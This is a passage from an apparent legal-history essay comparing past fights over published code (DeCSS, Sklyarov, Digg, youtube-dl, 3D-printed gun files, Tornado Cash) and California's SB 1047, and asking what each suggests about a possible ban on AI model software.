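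The longest contribution was a poem of 456 haiku stanzas that explains how to decrypt a DVD. Schoen sent it in anonymously in 2001 and later acknowledged writing it (Schoen, 2004).

The mathematician Phil Carmody turned DeCSS into a prime number. Any computer file is a string of ones and zeros, so it can be read as a single whole number. Software that unpacks a compressed file generally ignores data after its end, so Carmody could compress the source code and try different endings until the resulting number was prime, and the file would still unpack correctly. The prime, published in March 2001, had more than 1,000 digits. He later found a prime that was itself a working program. PrimePages' *illegal prime* asked whether these numbers are also illegal if distributing the code is.

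Touretzky argued that source code, machine code and a plain English description all convey the same ideas. If so, banning the code but allowing the description is arbitrary, and banning both is censorship of speech. Kaplan found Touretzky's demonstration convincing as far as it went, but Touretzky conceded on the stand that it did not prove the order too broad. It showed only that the order was either too broad or too narrow, and Kaplan did not have to decide which because the studios had not asked for a wider one.

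In November 2001 the appeals court agreed that code is speech if it conveys information to people, however few can read it. But code also makes computers do things, and the court held that the DMCA regulates only this function. It compared DeCSS to a skeleton key that opens jail cells, which a state may ban even if some copies have a slogan engraved on them. A rule aimed at function faces a less demanding test than censorship does. It must serve a substantial public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary, and the judges found that the ban on posting DeCSS met this test. They acknowledged that the choice was between impairing some communication and tolerating some decryption, and they left it to Congress.

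It is less clear how the ruling applies to the gallery. USENIX's *Other DeCSS Issues*, a slide from a 2002 talk by the law professor Pamela Samuelson, lists Touretzky's site, the haiku and the T-shirts as violations if one follows the court's analysis. Samuelson had backed Corley in a brief. The opinion gives some reason to doubt that they are all violations. The judges distinguished code from a recipe or a blueprint, which does nothing until a person understands it and acts, and a footnote treats prose instructions as clearly protected. On that reasoning, the haiku looks safe and the working prime number does not. The code on the T-shirt falls somewhere between, because somebody would have to type it in.

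No court settled the point. The film industry demanded that Touretzky remove DeCSS, but Linux Today's *A Thorn in Hollywood's Side* quotes him telling Wired that it had only sent threatening letters. Copyleft, the company that sold the T-shirts, became a defendant in the DeCSS litigation in the summer of 2000, according to Slashdot's *If You Can Put It On A T-Shirt, It's Speech*.

The gallery showed that no sharp line separates a program from a description of it. The judges more or less accepted this but did not think they needed such a line. Their reasoning would probably favour a government even more in a case about model weights, which people can't read.

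### Other courts, other results

Norway had no equivalent of the DMCA at the time. The legal news service Out-Law reported that prosecutors charged Johansen under a criminal provision against breaking into other people's data, after pressure from the Norwegian entertainment industry and the Motion Picture Association of America. They asked for a 90-day suspended sentence, a fine of $2,940 and the confiscation of his computer equipment. An Oslo court unanimously acquitted him in January 2003. An appeals court also acquitted him that December, and the judge said he was free to copy DVDs he had bought, according to CBS News' *DVD Hacker Hero Acquitted Again*. AFP's *Setback for Hollywood movie empire as DVD Jon acquitted* (2003) reports that Johansen told a newspaper he would celebrate by "watching a few DVDs on unauthorized equipment". Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2004, and Norway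 adopted its own rule against circumvention in 2005.

In California, republication did help the defendants. The association that licenses CSS used trade-secret law, which protects information only while it is secret, to sue Andrew Bunner and others who had posted DeCSS. Touretzky (2001), in *Dr. Touretzky Decl. in Support of Def. Bunner's Mo. for Sum. Judgment*, pointed out that the CSS sequence that unlocks the DVD drive was widely known and that several free DVD players for Unix already included the code. In February 2004 a state appeals court refused an injunction because the secret had probably been lost before the association went to court.

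The same copying had failed as a defence in New York. A ban on AI models would resemble the New York case more closely, because legislators would be responding to a danger that remains after a million people have the file.

### Dmitry Sklyarov and ElcomSoft

American prosecutors first used the criminal provisions of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act against a Russian programmer, Dmitry Sklyarov. His employer, the Moscow company ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed the restrictions on Adobe's e-books, which was legal in Russia. In July 2001, after Adobe had complained to the authorities, Sklyarov described the weaknesses of e-book security at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The FBI arrested him the next day.

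Programmers already had a grievance that year, because the music industry had threatened Edward Felten, a Princeton professor, over a talk on breaking the protection of digital music. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* cites the episode as a standard example of the law's effect on speech. A week after Sklyarov's arrest, protesters marched outside Adobe's headquarters in San Jose and in several other cities. Adobe met the EFF the same day and then joined it in calling for his release.

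The government didn't need Adobe's consent and continued the prosecution. Sklyarov got bail in August but could not go home until December, when prosecutors agreed to defer the charges against him and eventually drop them if he testified. They put his employer, ElcomSoft, on trial instead. In May 2002 the judge rejected the company's argument that the ban on circumvention tools violated free speech. That December the jury acquitted ElcomSoft on every count. The foreman told reporters that the jurors thought the product was illegal, but found the law confusing and doubted that the Russians had meant to break it. Because the crime requires wilfulness, the verdict correctly applied the statute and was not necessarily a protest against it.

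Public pressure changed Adobe's position within a week, because the people marching outside were the sort who bought its software. Any effect on the prosecutors is harder to find.

### The disc key on Digg

High-definition discs used a new encryption system, and by early 2007 hackers had found a key that unlocked many of them. The key was a 128-bit number, short enough to fit on one line of text. The consortium that ran the system sent letters demanding that websites remove it.

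Digg was a news site where users submitted links and voted them onto the front page. On 1 May 2007 its managers, who had received such a letter, began deleting stories that contained the key and closing some users' accounts. Users kept submitting the key until it filled the front page. That evening Kevin Rose, a founder, announced that Digg would stop deleting the stories and accept the consequences, and put the key in the title of his post. Elsewhere people sang the key, printed it on shirts and encoded it as the colours of a flag.

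The consortium seems never to have sued Digg. Its technical remedy was for makers of later discs to switch to new keys, but hackers published a replacement key before the end of May.

Posting the key took almost no effort and carried little risk, whereas proofreading the PGP books had taken volunteers many hours each. The size of the revolt therefore reflects how easy posting was as well as how strongly people felt. Model weights are too large to post in a comment, but people could post links to them. The revolt succeeded partly because Digg depended on unpaid users for everything it published, so it could not easily discipline them and stay in business.

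### youtube-dl and GitHub's defence fund

youtube-dl is an open-source program that saves videos from YouTube and many other sites. Journalists, archivists and teachers use it, as do people who want free music. On 23 October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) asked GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, to remove it along with 17 copies. Most takedown notices concern infringing copies. This one alleged mainly that youtube-dl circumvented a measure with which YouTube conceals the addresses of its video files. The RIAA also noted that the program's automated tests used music videos by Taylor Swift, Justin Timberlake and Icona Pop.

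GitHub complied with the takedown notice, but users reposted the code widely. One of them exploited a quirk of the site to make the code appear in the public repository where GitHub posts the takedown notices it receives.

The maintainers, meanwhile, got legal help from the EFF. It wrote to GitHub that youtube-dl circumvents no copy protection because, like any web browser, it runs the instructions that YouTube sends to every visitor. The maintainers also replaced the tests that used commercial songs. GitHub restored the project on 16 November, less than four weeks after removing it. It promised that lawyers and technical experts would review future circumvention claims, and that it would leave a project up if the claim was unclear. It also set aside $1 million for a fund to defend open-source developers against unwarranted claims.

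The protest copies kept the program available in the meantime, but the letter and the edited tests gave GitHub grounds for restoring it. The company had a commercial motive too, since it needs developers to trust it with their work. No American court ruled on whether youtube-dl violates the DMCA. In Germany, record companies sued the firm that hosted the project's website, and a Hamburg court ruled against the firm in 2023.

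GitHub's protection also has limits. In February 2024 Nintendo sued the makers of Yuzu, a free program that ran Switch games on ordinary computers, arguing that it circumvented the console's encryption. The developers settled within days for $2.4 million and ended the project. Fans had made thousands of copies, and that spring GitHub removed more than 8,500 of them at once after a notice from Nintendo. Some versions continued elsewhere, but a host can remove copies on this scale if the original authors have already conceded.

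### The law since DeCSS

Corley did not take his case to the Supreme Court, and the tool ban still stands. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, and Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, also challenged section 1201 on free-speech grounds with the EFF's help, but a federal appeals court in Washington rejected their challenge in August 2024.

Better programs soon replaced DeCSS. VLC, a free video player that grew out of one of the Unix projects Touretzky mentioned, has played encrypted DVDs for more than two decades using a decryption library developed in France. The law still affects how people get that library, so Debian leaves it out of its own archive and offers a small package that fetches it from elsewhere. DVD sales in the United States kept growing until the mid-2000s, so the spread of the code did not ruin the business the studios had sued to protect.

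The law has changed mostly through the exemptions. The first round, in October 2000, exempted only two narrow classes of works, according to *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2001). Later rounds exempted the use of film clips in teaching and documentaries, the removal of restrictions on phones, security research and the repair of many devices. In 2003 officials rejected a request to let people play their own DVDs on Linux, the purpose Johansen had claimed. In 2024 they declined to exempt researchers who bypass the safeguards of generative AI systems to test them for bias and other harms.

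Public opposition has changed the outcome at least once. After the Librarian of Congress let an exemption for unlocking mobile phones lapse, about 114,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and in 2014 Congress passed a law that restored it. The petitioners were mostly ordinary phone owners, and they broke no law in seeking the change.

None of these exemptions allows anyone to publish a tool. In 2025, Echelon, a maker of exercise bikes, issued a software update that stopped its machines from working properly unless they connected to the company's servers. The Fulu Foundation, a consumer-rights group, offered $20,000 to anyone who could undo the change. Ricky Witherspoon, who makes an app that used to work with the bikes, succeeded and won the money. He did not release his software, because he and the foundation concluded that doing so would violate section 1201.

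## 3D-printed gun files and Tornado Cash: security agencies act against published code

The film studios and record companies went to court to protect their income, but the American government has acted against published code because it feared the code would arm or finance dangerous people, which is much closer to the reasoning behind an AI software ban. In 2013 the State Department told a Texas group to take down its designs for a plastic pistol. In 2022 the Treasury put sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from.

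### The Liberator and the letter of May 2013

Cody Wilson, a law student, led Defense Distributed, a group that designs guns for people to make at home and publishes the files. A 3D printer follows a digital model to build an object from thin layers of plastic, so anyone with the files and a suitable printer can make the gun parts.

A company objected to the files before any official did. After the school shooting at Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012, the printer manufacturer MakerBot removed gun designs from Thingiverse, its site for sharing models, saying they broke its terms of use (AIwire, 2013). Defense Distributed hosted such files in its own library, DEFCAD.

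In May 2013 Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of plastic. Dezeen's *US government blocks downloads of 3D-printed gun* attributes the usual figure of over 100,000 downloads in two days to the group itself, and that figure doesn't show how many people printed the pistol. On 8 May the State Department wrote that the group should treat the Liberator and nine other sets of files as controlled military data until officials had decided their status. The department relied on the same export rules that had once covered PGP, and regarded posting a file where foreigners could download it as an export.

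"We have to comply," Wilson told Forbes, according to Motherboard's *After 100000 downloads State Department orders 3D printed gun files taken down*. He took the files off his servers and put up a red banner saying that the government claimed control of the information, but he said it might be impossible to remove the data from public access. In the federal appeals court opinion *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, Davis (2016) noted that people were still sharing all the files on sites such as The Pirate Bay.

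The rules did nothing to stop Americans from getting the files. Federal law let them make an untraceable gun for their own use, and Davis pointed out that this would remain legal whoever won the case.

### Who supported Defense Distributed

Defense Distributed asked the State Department to rule on its files, waited nearly two years and then sued in 2015. By EFF's account, the department answered only after the lawsuit began, and concluded that most of the files needed a licence. EFF filed a brief supporting the group, arguing that a licensing scheme for speech must have clear standards, prompt deadlines and supervision by judges, and that the export rules had none of these. It also called the case a direct parallel to Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption code.

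Apart from the EFF, programmers seem to have given little support to publishing the gun files. Hundreds of websites had posted DeCSS when the studios sued over it, but gun-rights groups made the best-organised effort to republish the gun files, opening a site called Code Is Free Speech in July 2018. Facebook blocked links to it. That summer somebody also sold the Liberator's code as a paperback, like the PGP books, until Amazon withdrew it.

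Programmers' views on guns differ far more than their views on encryption. The 3D-printing business has mostly sided with regulators, and some companies now use AI to find and remove gun designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts*. The same article describes an uproar among hobbyists over moves by California, New York and other states to restrict the printers themselves, which could make it hard to print a harmless part that looks like a piece of a gun. Many people who had no wish to defend Wilson's pistol evidently objected to losing the use of their own machines. Developers might respond to an AI software ban in the same way, with little sympathy for the publisher of a hacking model but a good deal of anger if the rules caught ordinary projects.

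Later gun designs came increasingly from hobbyists who used pseudonyms. The best known, a man in Germany who called himself JStark, released the design for a semi-automatic carbine in 2020, and rebels in Myanmar have since made copies of the gun. He had no company that American officials could have written to.

### Losing in court, then winning a settlement

In 2016 the appeals court refused to let Defense Distributed post its files while the case went on. The majority accepted that the group's constitutional interest was very strong but held that the government's interest in keeping weapons data from foreign enemies was stronger. It did not decide whether the files were speech.

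The judges also reasoned that the harm from publication would be permanent, because nobody could take the files back if the government later won, whereas forbidding publication would only delay the group if it won. A developer asking to release model weights during a lawsuit would face the same reasoning, and the government would have useful evidence in Casper and colleagues' account of weights that nobody can take back.

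The Supreme Court declined to take the case in January 2018, and the government seemed to be winning. In April the government was still asking the trial court to dismiss the lawsuit, but that month it also reached a tentative settlement, which the parties signed on 29 June, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *Analysis of settlement agreement reached in 3D gun printing case*. The government promised to remove the files from the Munitions List permanently, to exempt them in the meantime, to send the group a letter approving their unlimited release, and to let any American use them. It also paid $39,581 towards the group's costs, as WorldECR's *Defense Distributed wins right to publish gun blueprint online* (2018) reported. No court had ordered these terms, and the most likely explanation for them is that a new administration was friendlier to gun owners.

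Defense Distributed put the files back online on 27 July, but a group of states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release on 31 July. Eventually nineteen states and the District of Columbia joined the case, *State of Washington v. United States Department of State*. Their *Complaint* described Defense Distributed's aim as unrestricted access to firearms worldwide. The judge's order stopped uploads to the internet but still allowed mailing the files within the United States, so from August Defense Distributed sold them on USB drives and memory cards, a lawful workaround much like exporting PGP on paper.

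The federal government meanwhile tried to move the files from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's looser ones. The states obtained an injunction against that too, in March 2020, but an appeals court lifted it in April 2021, and the change took effect on 26 May (Federal Register, 2021). According to *The Commerce Department could hold the key*, by Everytown, which campaigns for gun control, the states had argued that the move "would effectively deregulate" the files. That claim is somewhat too strong, because the Commerce Department requires a licence to post a file online if the file is ready to feed into a printer and would produce the regulated core of a gun.

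### New Jersey's law and the position today

New Jersey went further than the federal government. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened Defense Distributed with legal action unless it stopped publishing the files for the state's residents, and the group complied within days. In November the legislature made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. The law applies even if the files are given away for free, and it treats an attempt to distribute them the same as distributing them. Crimes of this class usually carry five to ten years in prison.

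Defense Distributed obeyed this law as well. It resumed publishing its files in 2020, but it screens visitors and turns away New Jersey residents without a federal firearms licence and anyone outside the United States. It also challenged New Jersey's law in court.

Defense Distributed has so far lost its lawsuit. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that the First Amendment does not cover code merely because it is code. People who publish code have to show that the use the law restricts expresses or communicates ideas. Judges should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it conveys. Programmers often compare source code to a musical score, which few people can read but which is plainly expressive. Krause rejected the comparison because a score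 has no purely functional use, whereas writing code can be like building a car engine.

The decision left open whether gun files are speech. Defense Distributed had claimed that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but it did not explain what each kind of file contained or how people used it, and it turned down a chance to add those details.

In August 2026 its lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Blackman and Flores, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). They point out that another appeals court, in the law professor Peter Junger's case about encryption code, treated source code as protected from the outset and considered its function only when weighing the government's reasons. Krause considers function first, so a publisher who fails to show that the code is expressive loses before the state has to justify anything. Under that approach,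 someone publishing model weights would first have to explain what they are communicating to another person through the numbers.

New Jersey at first declined to respond to the petition. The justices asked for a response, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's public docket, *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The petition was still pending at the start of December.

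Defense Distributed won a different case in August 2026, when a federal judge in Texas ruled that a 2022 regulation of gun kits and parts violated the right to bear arms, according to The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026). The ruling concerns hardware and does not change the law on files. If anything, state action against the files is spreading. *Third Circuit code is speech just not for guns* (2026), on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, complains that California is pursuing people thousands of miles away for hosting gun code and that several other states are considering laws like New Jersey's.

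### What a cryptocurrency mixer does

Ethereum is a public ledger that many computers around the world keep jointly. It records payments in a currency called ether and stores programs, called smart contracts, that anyone can run. Addresses on the ledger carry no names, but every payment is visible, so anyone who connects an address to a person, for instance through a donation page, can see that person's payments.

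Tornado Cash is a mixer, which breaks the link between the address that pays money in and the address that takes it out. Users pay equal sums into a common pool. For each deposit, the user's software creates a secret number and stores a scrambled version of it in the pool's contract. The user later withdraws the same sum to a new address by supplying a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that he knows one of the secrets without revealing which. The contract also records a one-time code so that nobody can withdraw the same deposit twice. An observer learns only that one of the depositors has taken money out, so each user's privacy depends on how many others use the pool.

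Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev were the best-known developers of Tornado Cash, which began in 2019. In 2020, after a procedure involving more than a thousand volunteers, they permanently gave up the power to alter its main contracts. From then on the contracts ran without an operator, though the developers still maintained a website that made them easy to use.

People have honest reasons to want this privacy, such as paying an employee without showing him the company's savings, but thieves wanted it too. On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash. The Treasury said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer, including over $455 million that North Korean state hackers had stolen. The North Korean thefts were real, but the $7 billion was nearly everything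 that had ever passed through the service, including lawful deposits.

### Intermediaries

Companies connected to Tornado Cash reacted within hours or days. GitHub deleted the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts. Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, froze the funds held at the listed addresses. Companies that connect apps to Ethereum blocked requests to the mixer, and its website went offline.

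The sanctions did not clearly require GitHub to delete anything. OFAC had listed the mixer's website and blockchain addresses, but not its source code. But a company can owe civil penalties for breaking sanctions even if it didn't mean to, and hosting one free project was hardly worth that risk. Hosts of AI models would probably be just as cautious if a ban left it unclear exactly what was illegal.

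Some companies that process Ethereum payments also excluded Tornado Cash transactions. Ethereum records payments in batches called blocks, and whoever assembles a block chooses what goes into it. Ethermine, a group that pooled computing power to produce blocks, had processed more Tornado Cash transactions than anyone else but stopped after the sanctions were announced, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). In *Blockchain Censorship* (2023), Wahrstätter and colleagues found that 46 per cent of the Ethereum blocks they examined came from operators who meant to comply with the sanctions. MEV Watch, a website that tracked the intermediaries passing blocks along, put the daily share near 80 per cent in November 2022 and below half by the following February, after some operators had switched to intermediaries that excluded nothing.

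Even at these shares, operators delayed the payments but did not stop them. Ethereum adds a block every twelve seconds, and a payment needs only one willing operator. If four blocks in five exclude a payment, it waits about a minute on average. Wahrstätter and colleagues found that the average wait for a Tornado Cash transaction rose from about 16 seconds to 29 between August and November 2022. To stop these payments, almost all operators would have had to exclude them.

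### Green's republication and the Treasury's clarification

Matthew Green, who teaches cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, had used the Tornado Cash code in his classes and had already challenged the DMCA's ban on circumvention. About two weeks after the sanctions, he put a copy of the code on GitHub under his own name. His lawyers from the EFF argued that publishing it was protected speech and that students and researchers needed to read it. GitHub left the copy up.

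Publishing the code was less defiant than it looked, because Green was testing how far the sanctions reached, with legal counsel at hand. He published it openly, as people do in civil disobedience, but he maintained that he was breaking no law, and he did not run the mixer or send money through it.

On 13 September the Treasury settled the point in Green's favour, saying that Americans could copy the code, post it online, discuss it, teach it and print it in textbooks, provided they did not take part in a prohibited transaction. GitHub then restored the project's code in read-only form. Green's act probably helped, but the Treasury was under other pressure too. A member of Congress had written to it in August to ask how it could sanction software, and in early September users had filed a lawsuit funded by Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange.

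Programmers gave Tornado Cash more support than they had given the gun files, nearly all of it lawful. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, said publicly that he had used the mixer to give money to Ukraine when this was legal. About fifty people demonstrated in Amsterdam after Pertsev's arrest there. Money for lawyers was a more lasting form of help. In 2025 the Ethereum Foundation, which funds Ethereum's development, gave $500,000 towards Storm's defence.

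### Anonymous users

Some anonymous users openly defied the sanctions. In the first days, somebody sent small sums through the mixer to the known addresses of celebrities, including the television host Jimmy Fallon. The recipients could not refuse the transfers, so they received money from a sanctioned source. The Treasury responded that it would not prioritize such cases.

Others kept using the mixer. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* reports that 487 addresses deposited 47,056.8 ether, worth $62.59 million, between 9 August and 1 October 2022. Only 75 of them had made a deposit before the sanctions, but the other 412 did not necessarily belong to new users. The paper suggests that users may have been trying to avoid rejection by exchanges and other services that refuse addresses linked to the mixer, which is easy to do with a fresh address.

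The average deposit per address was about $129,000, which fits people with a strong financial reason to hide large sums better than it fits protesters, though the total deposited does not show how many of them were thieves. That total works out to a little over $1 million a day. If the Treasury's $7 billion is roughly the mixer's lifetime volume, the daily average before the sanctions was around $6 million. The comparison is crude because the price of ether had fallen a long way by the summer of 2022, but the mixer seems to have lost most of its business.

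*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked Tornado Cash on Ethereum and two similar ledgers from January 2020 to June 2025, measuring weekly deposits and withdrawals, the money held in the pools and the number of first-time addresses. Use fell steeply after the sanctions, the pools for large sums emptied first, and activity did not recover after the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The study attributes the decline to legal and reputational shocks, because the contracts worked throughout.

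A mixer also becomes less private for the remaining users each time someone leaves, so cautious users who leave out of fear drive out others who would have ignored the sanctions. A downloaded AI model works just as well if everybody else has deleted it, so the collapse of Tornado Cash is a poor guide to how quickly people would stop using a banned model. The data also end only three months after the delisting, when Storm was still awaiting trial, so they can't show whether users would have returned once the legal danger had passed.

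### The sanctions in court

The users won their lawsuit on appeal in November 2024. The Treasury had acted under a law that lets it block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The appeals court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody owns them, controls them or can keep others from using them. The judges acknowledged the harm that North Korean hackers do but said updating the law was up to Congress.

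The developers' decision to give up control had therefore saved the contracts from the sanctions. But the court was interpreting one statute, which Congress could change, and did not find a constitutional right to publish or use such software. A ban on AI models that named the forbidden files and acts would apply regardless of who owned the files.

On 21 March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list, but said it was still worried about North Korean hacking. It argued that this ended the dispute. The trial judge disagreed, and in April he declared the sanctions unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them.

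### Pertsev and Storm

Dutch investigators arrested Pertsev, a Russian Tornado Cash developer living in the Netherlands, two days after the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. It held that Tornado Cash worked exactly as he and his colleagues had designed it, and that they had done almost nothing to stop criminals from using it. He appealed, and in February 2025 the courts released him under electronic monitoring while he prepared his case.

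American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023. Semenov has not stood trial. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison, and could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Prosecutors said he had run and profited from a service that he knew criminals used, while his supporters saw him as a programmer on trial for writing software.

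Neither man's conviction rested on publishing source code alone. Both had built and maintained a working service that moved other people's money. Someone who uploads model weights and does nothing more with them is in a different position, closer to Green's.

Storm's case is still open. His lawyers asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to set the guilty verdict aside, and she heard argument in April 2026 without ruling. Prosecutors wanted to retry him in October 2026 on the two undecided charges, each carrying up to twenty years, but she set the trial for 26 April 2027, according to CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash*. His lawyers now also cite a March 2026 Supreme Court decision on internet providers whose customers infringe copyright. The justices held unanimously that a provider is liable only if it intended the infringement, for example by encouraging it or by offering a service designed for it, and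 that merely knowing about it is not enough. The two sides could still dispute whether a mixer fits that description.

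## SB 1047: the campaign against California's AI safety bill

Defense Distributed and the makers of Tornado Cash had already published their code when governments acted against them. In 2024 AI developers in California could fight a bill before it became law, and they won. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have made developers of the largest AI models write safety plans and answer in court if breaking the rules led to a catastrophe. It did not ban AI software, and no open-weight model of the time was large enough to fall under it, but many opponents still fought it as an attack on open source.

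### What the bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to "covered models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, which came out later, would have needed about 33 and 20 times as much training to reach the operations threshold. The MIRI draft would prohibit training at a hundredth of that threshold.

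The bill required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan explaining how the company would test it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year.

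The state attorney general could sue a developer who broke these rules. Civil penalties applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. Courts could also award damages.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, stressed that the bill created no licensing system and set no upper limit on computing power. That was accurate, but one clause did forbid developers to make a model available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it, or a modified copy, would cause or materially enable a critical harm. An earlier draft had only told developers to "refrain" from such releases. The committee thought this might require them only to try to avoid such releases, and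 changed it to a plain prohibition.

### How the amendments changed it

Legislators rewrote the bill several times, so an objection that was fair in May could be out of date by September. In June, the committee removed an exemption for developers who could show that their model would have no hazardous capabilities. They had to show this before training, when there was no model to test. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, by the AI Alliance, an association whose members include IBM and Meta, called that requirement impracticable, and the committee agreed that it was confusing. But the association had wanted a workable exemption, and the committee instead gave every developer of a covered model the same duties.

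Wiener made larger concessions on 15 August. Nathan Calvin listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. The table compares the terms that open developers disliked most after the June hearing with the text that passed. A "derivative" is a copy of a covered model, either unchanged or modified by somebody else.

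| Term | After the June hearing | As passed in August |
|---|---|---|
| Models that the developer must be able to shut down | The covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Developer's report on the model's risks | Signed under penalty of perjury | Signed, with no new criminal liability |
| Standard for the safety plan | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
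| Fine-tuning that makes someone a developer | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | The same, if the computing also costs over $10 million |
| Body that can change the computing thresholds | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with the approval of a nine-member board |

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought these changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly. From the New World, a newsletter that campaigned against the bill, still complained that Wiener had eliminated the Frontier Model Division "in name only", by renaming it the Board of Frontier Models. The newsletter was wrong about the board, which was already in the June text as the division's supervisor. But a state body could still change the computing threshold, though not the $100 million one.

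### The letters

Most of the dated letters against the bill came after the Senate passed it 32–1 in May. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and invests in AI, had attacked it by 11 July in a letter in his newsletter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. On 11 July somebody started a Change.org petition based on the letter, *Protect Open Source AI Innovation*. An archived copy of the petition shows a count of three, apparently the number of signatures.

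Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, sent Wiener fourteen pages of objections on 2 August. He had written to the firm a month earlier, accusing it of fearmongering.

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) sent a more measured letter on 8 August. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI is a non-profit that trains and releases open models. They supported responsible AI development and praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster for researchers. They asked Wiener to define "reasonable assurance", to set rules for updating the thresholds, and to reconsider whether a developer could name tests that would show other people's modified copies were safe. They also asked him to broaden his definition of an open-source model, because many developers release models with some restrictions on use.

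A week later Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in American negligence law. He also let developers record their tests before release, when they had a model to test, instead of specifying them before training. The final text did not define open-source models. The letter was probably not the only cause of these changes, since Wiener also said he had addressed Anthropic's main concerns, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*.

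When the bill reached Newsom, Mozilla welcomed many of the changes but still asked him to pursue alternatives. It objected that a state board would oversee the computing thresholds without a duty to update them as AI proved safe. The final text did require yearly updates and was meant to apply the thresholds to models that posed a significant risk, but it didn't guarantee that the thresholds would rise.

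In September 228 signatories asked Newsom for a veto in an *Open Letter*. At least four of them appear on the list twice.

### Prison for developers

Ng's most alarming claim was that developers could go to jail. Under the July text, a senior officer had to describe the harms a model might cause and sign under penalty of perjury. Ng asked how a team could do this when leading researchers disagreed about the dangers. He imagined a prosecutor persuading a jury, years after a release, that the safeguards had not been "reasonable".

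This mixed up two parts of the bill. Perjury means lying wilfully under oath, so a developer who made an honest mistake about a risk would not have committed it. A civil court would have decided whether safeguards had been reasonable, and it could have ordered payment but not imprisonment. Wiener called the talk of criminal liability misleading. Andreessen Horowitz granted that he was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but correctly insisted that the bill's text included criminal liability.

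The firm also argued, more convincingly, that officers afraid of omitting something would list every danger their lawyers could think of, and the state would learn very little from the reports. The August amendments removed the perjury clause, and with it the threat of prison, before the bill passed.

### The end of open release

Opponents who said the bill would stop companies from publishing weights usually cited its requirement that companies be able to shut a model down and their responsibility for what other people did with it.

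The AI Alliance read the bill's early text as requiring developers to switch off copies that strangers had downloaded, which would have made open release impossible. Wiener replied that the duty covered only models within the developer's control, and the Assembly committee wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy". Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the June text did not fully support this, because the words "controlled by a developer" followed "derivatives" but not "covered model". The gap probably mattered little, since the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, but the version legislators passed has the words after both terms.

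The claim still had political influence. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and one of the best-known AI researchers, argued in *Fortune* that the "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, quotes an article that calls this false and reports that members of Congress who opposed the bill cited her prominently.

The argument about responsibility for derivatives was much stronger. The bill required a developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor modified copies of it would cause critical harm, and barred the release of a model if the risk was unreasonable. Removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning is cheap. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection itself doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning that used up to almost a third of the original computing power. It cited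 leaked figures that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data.

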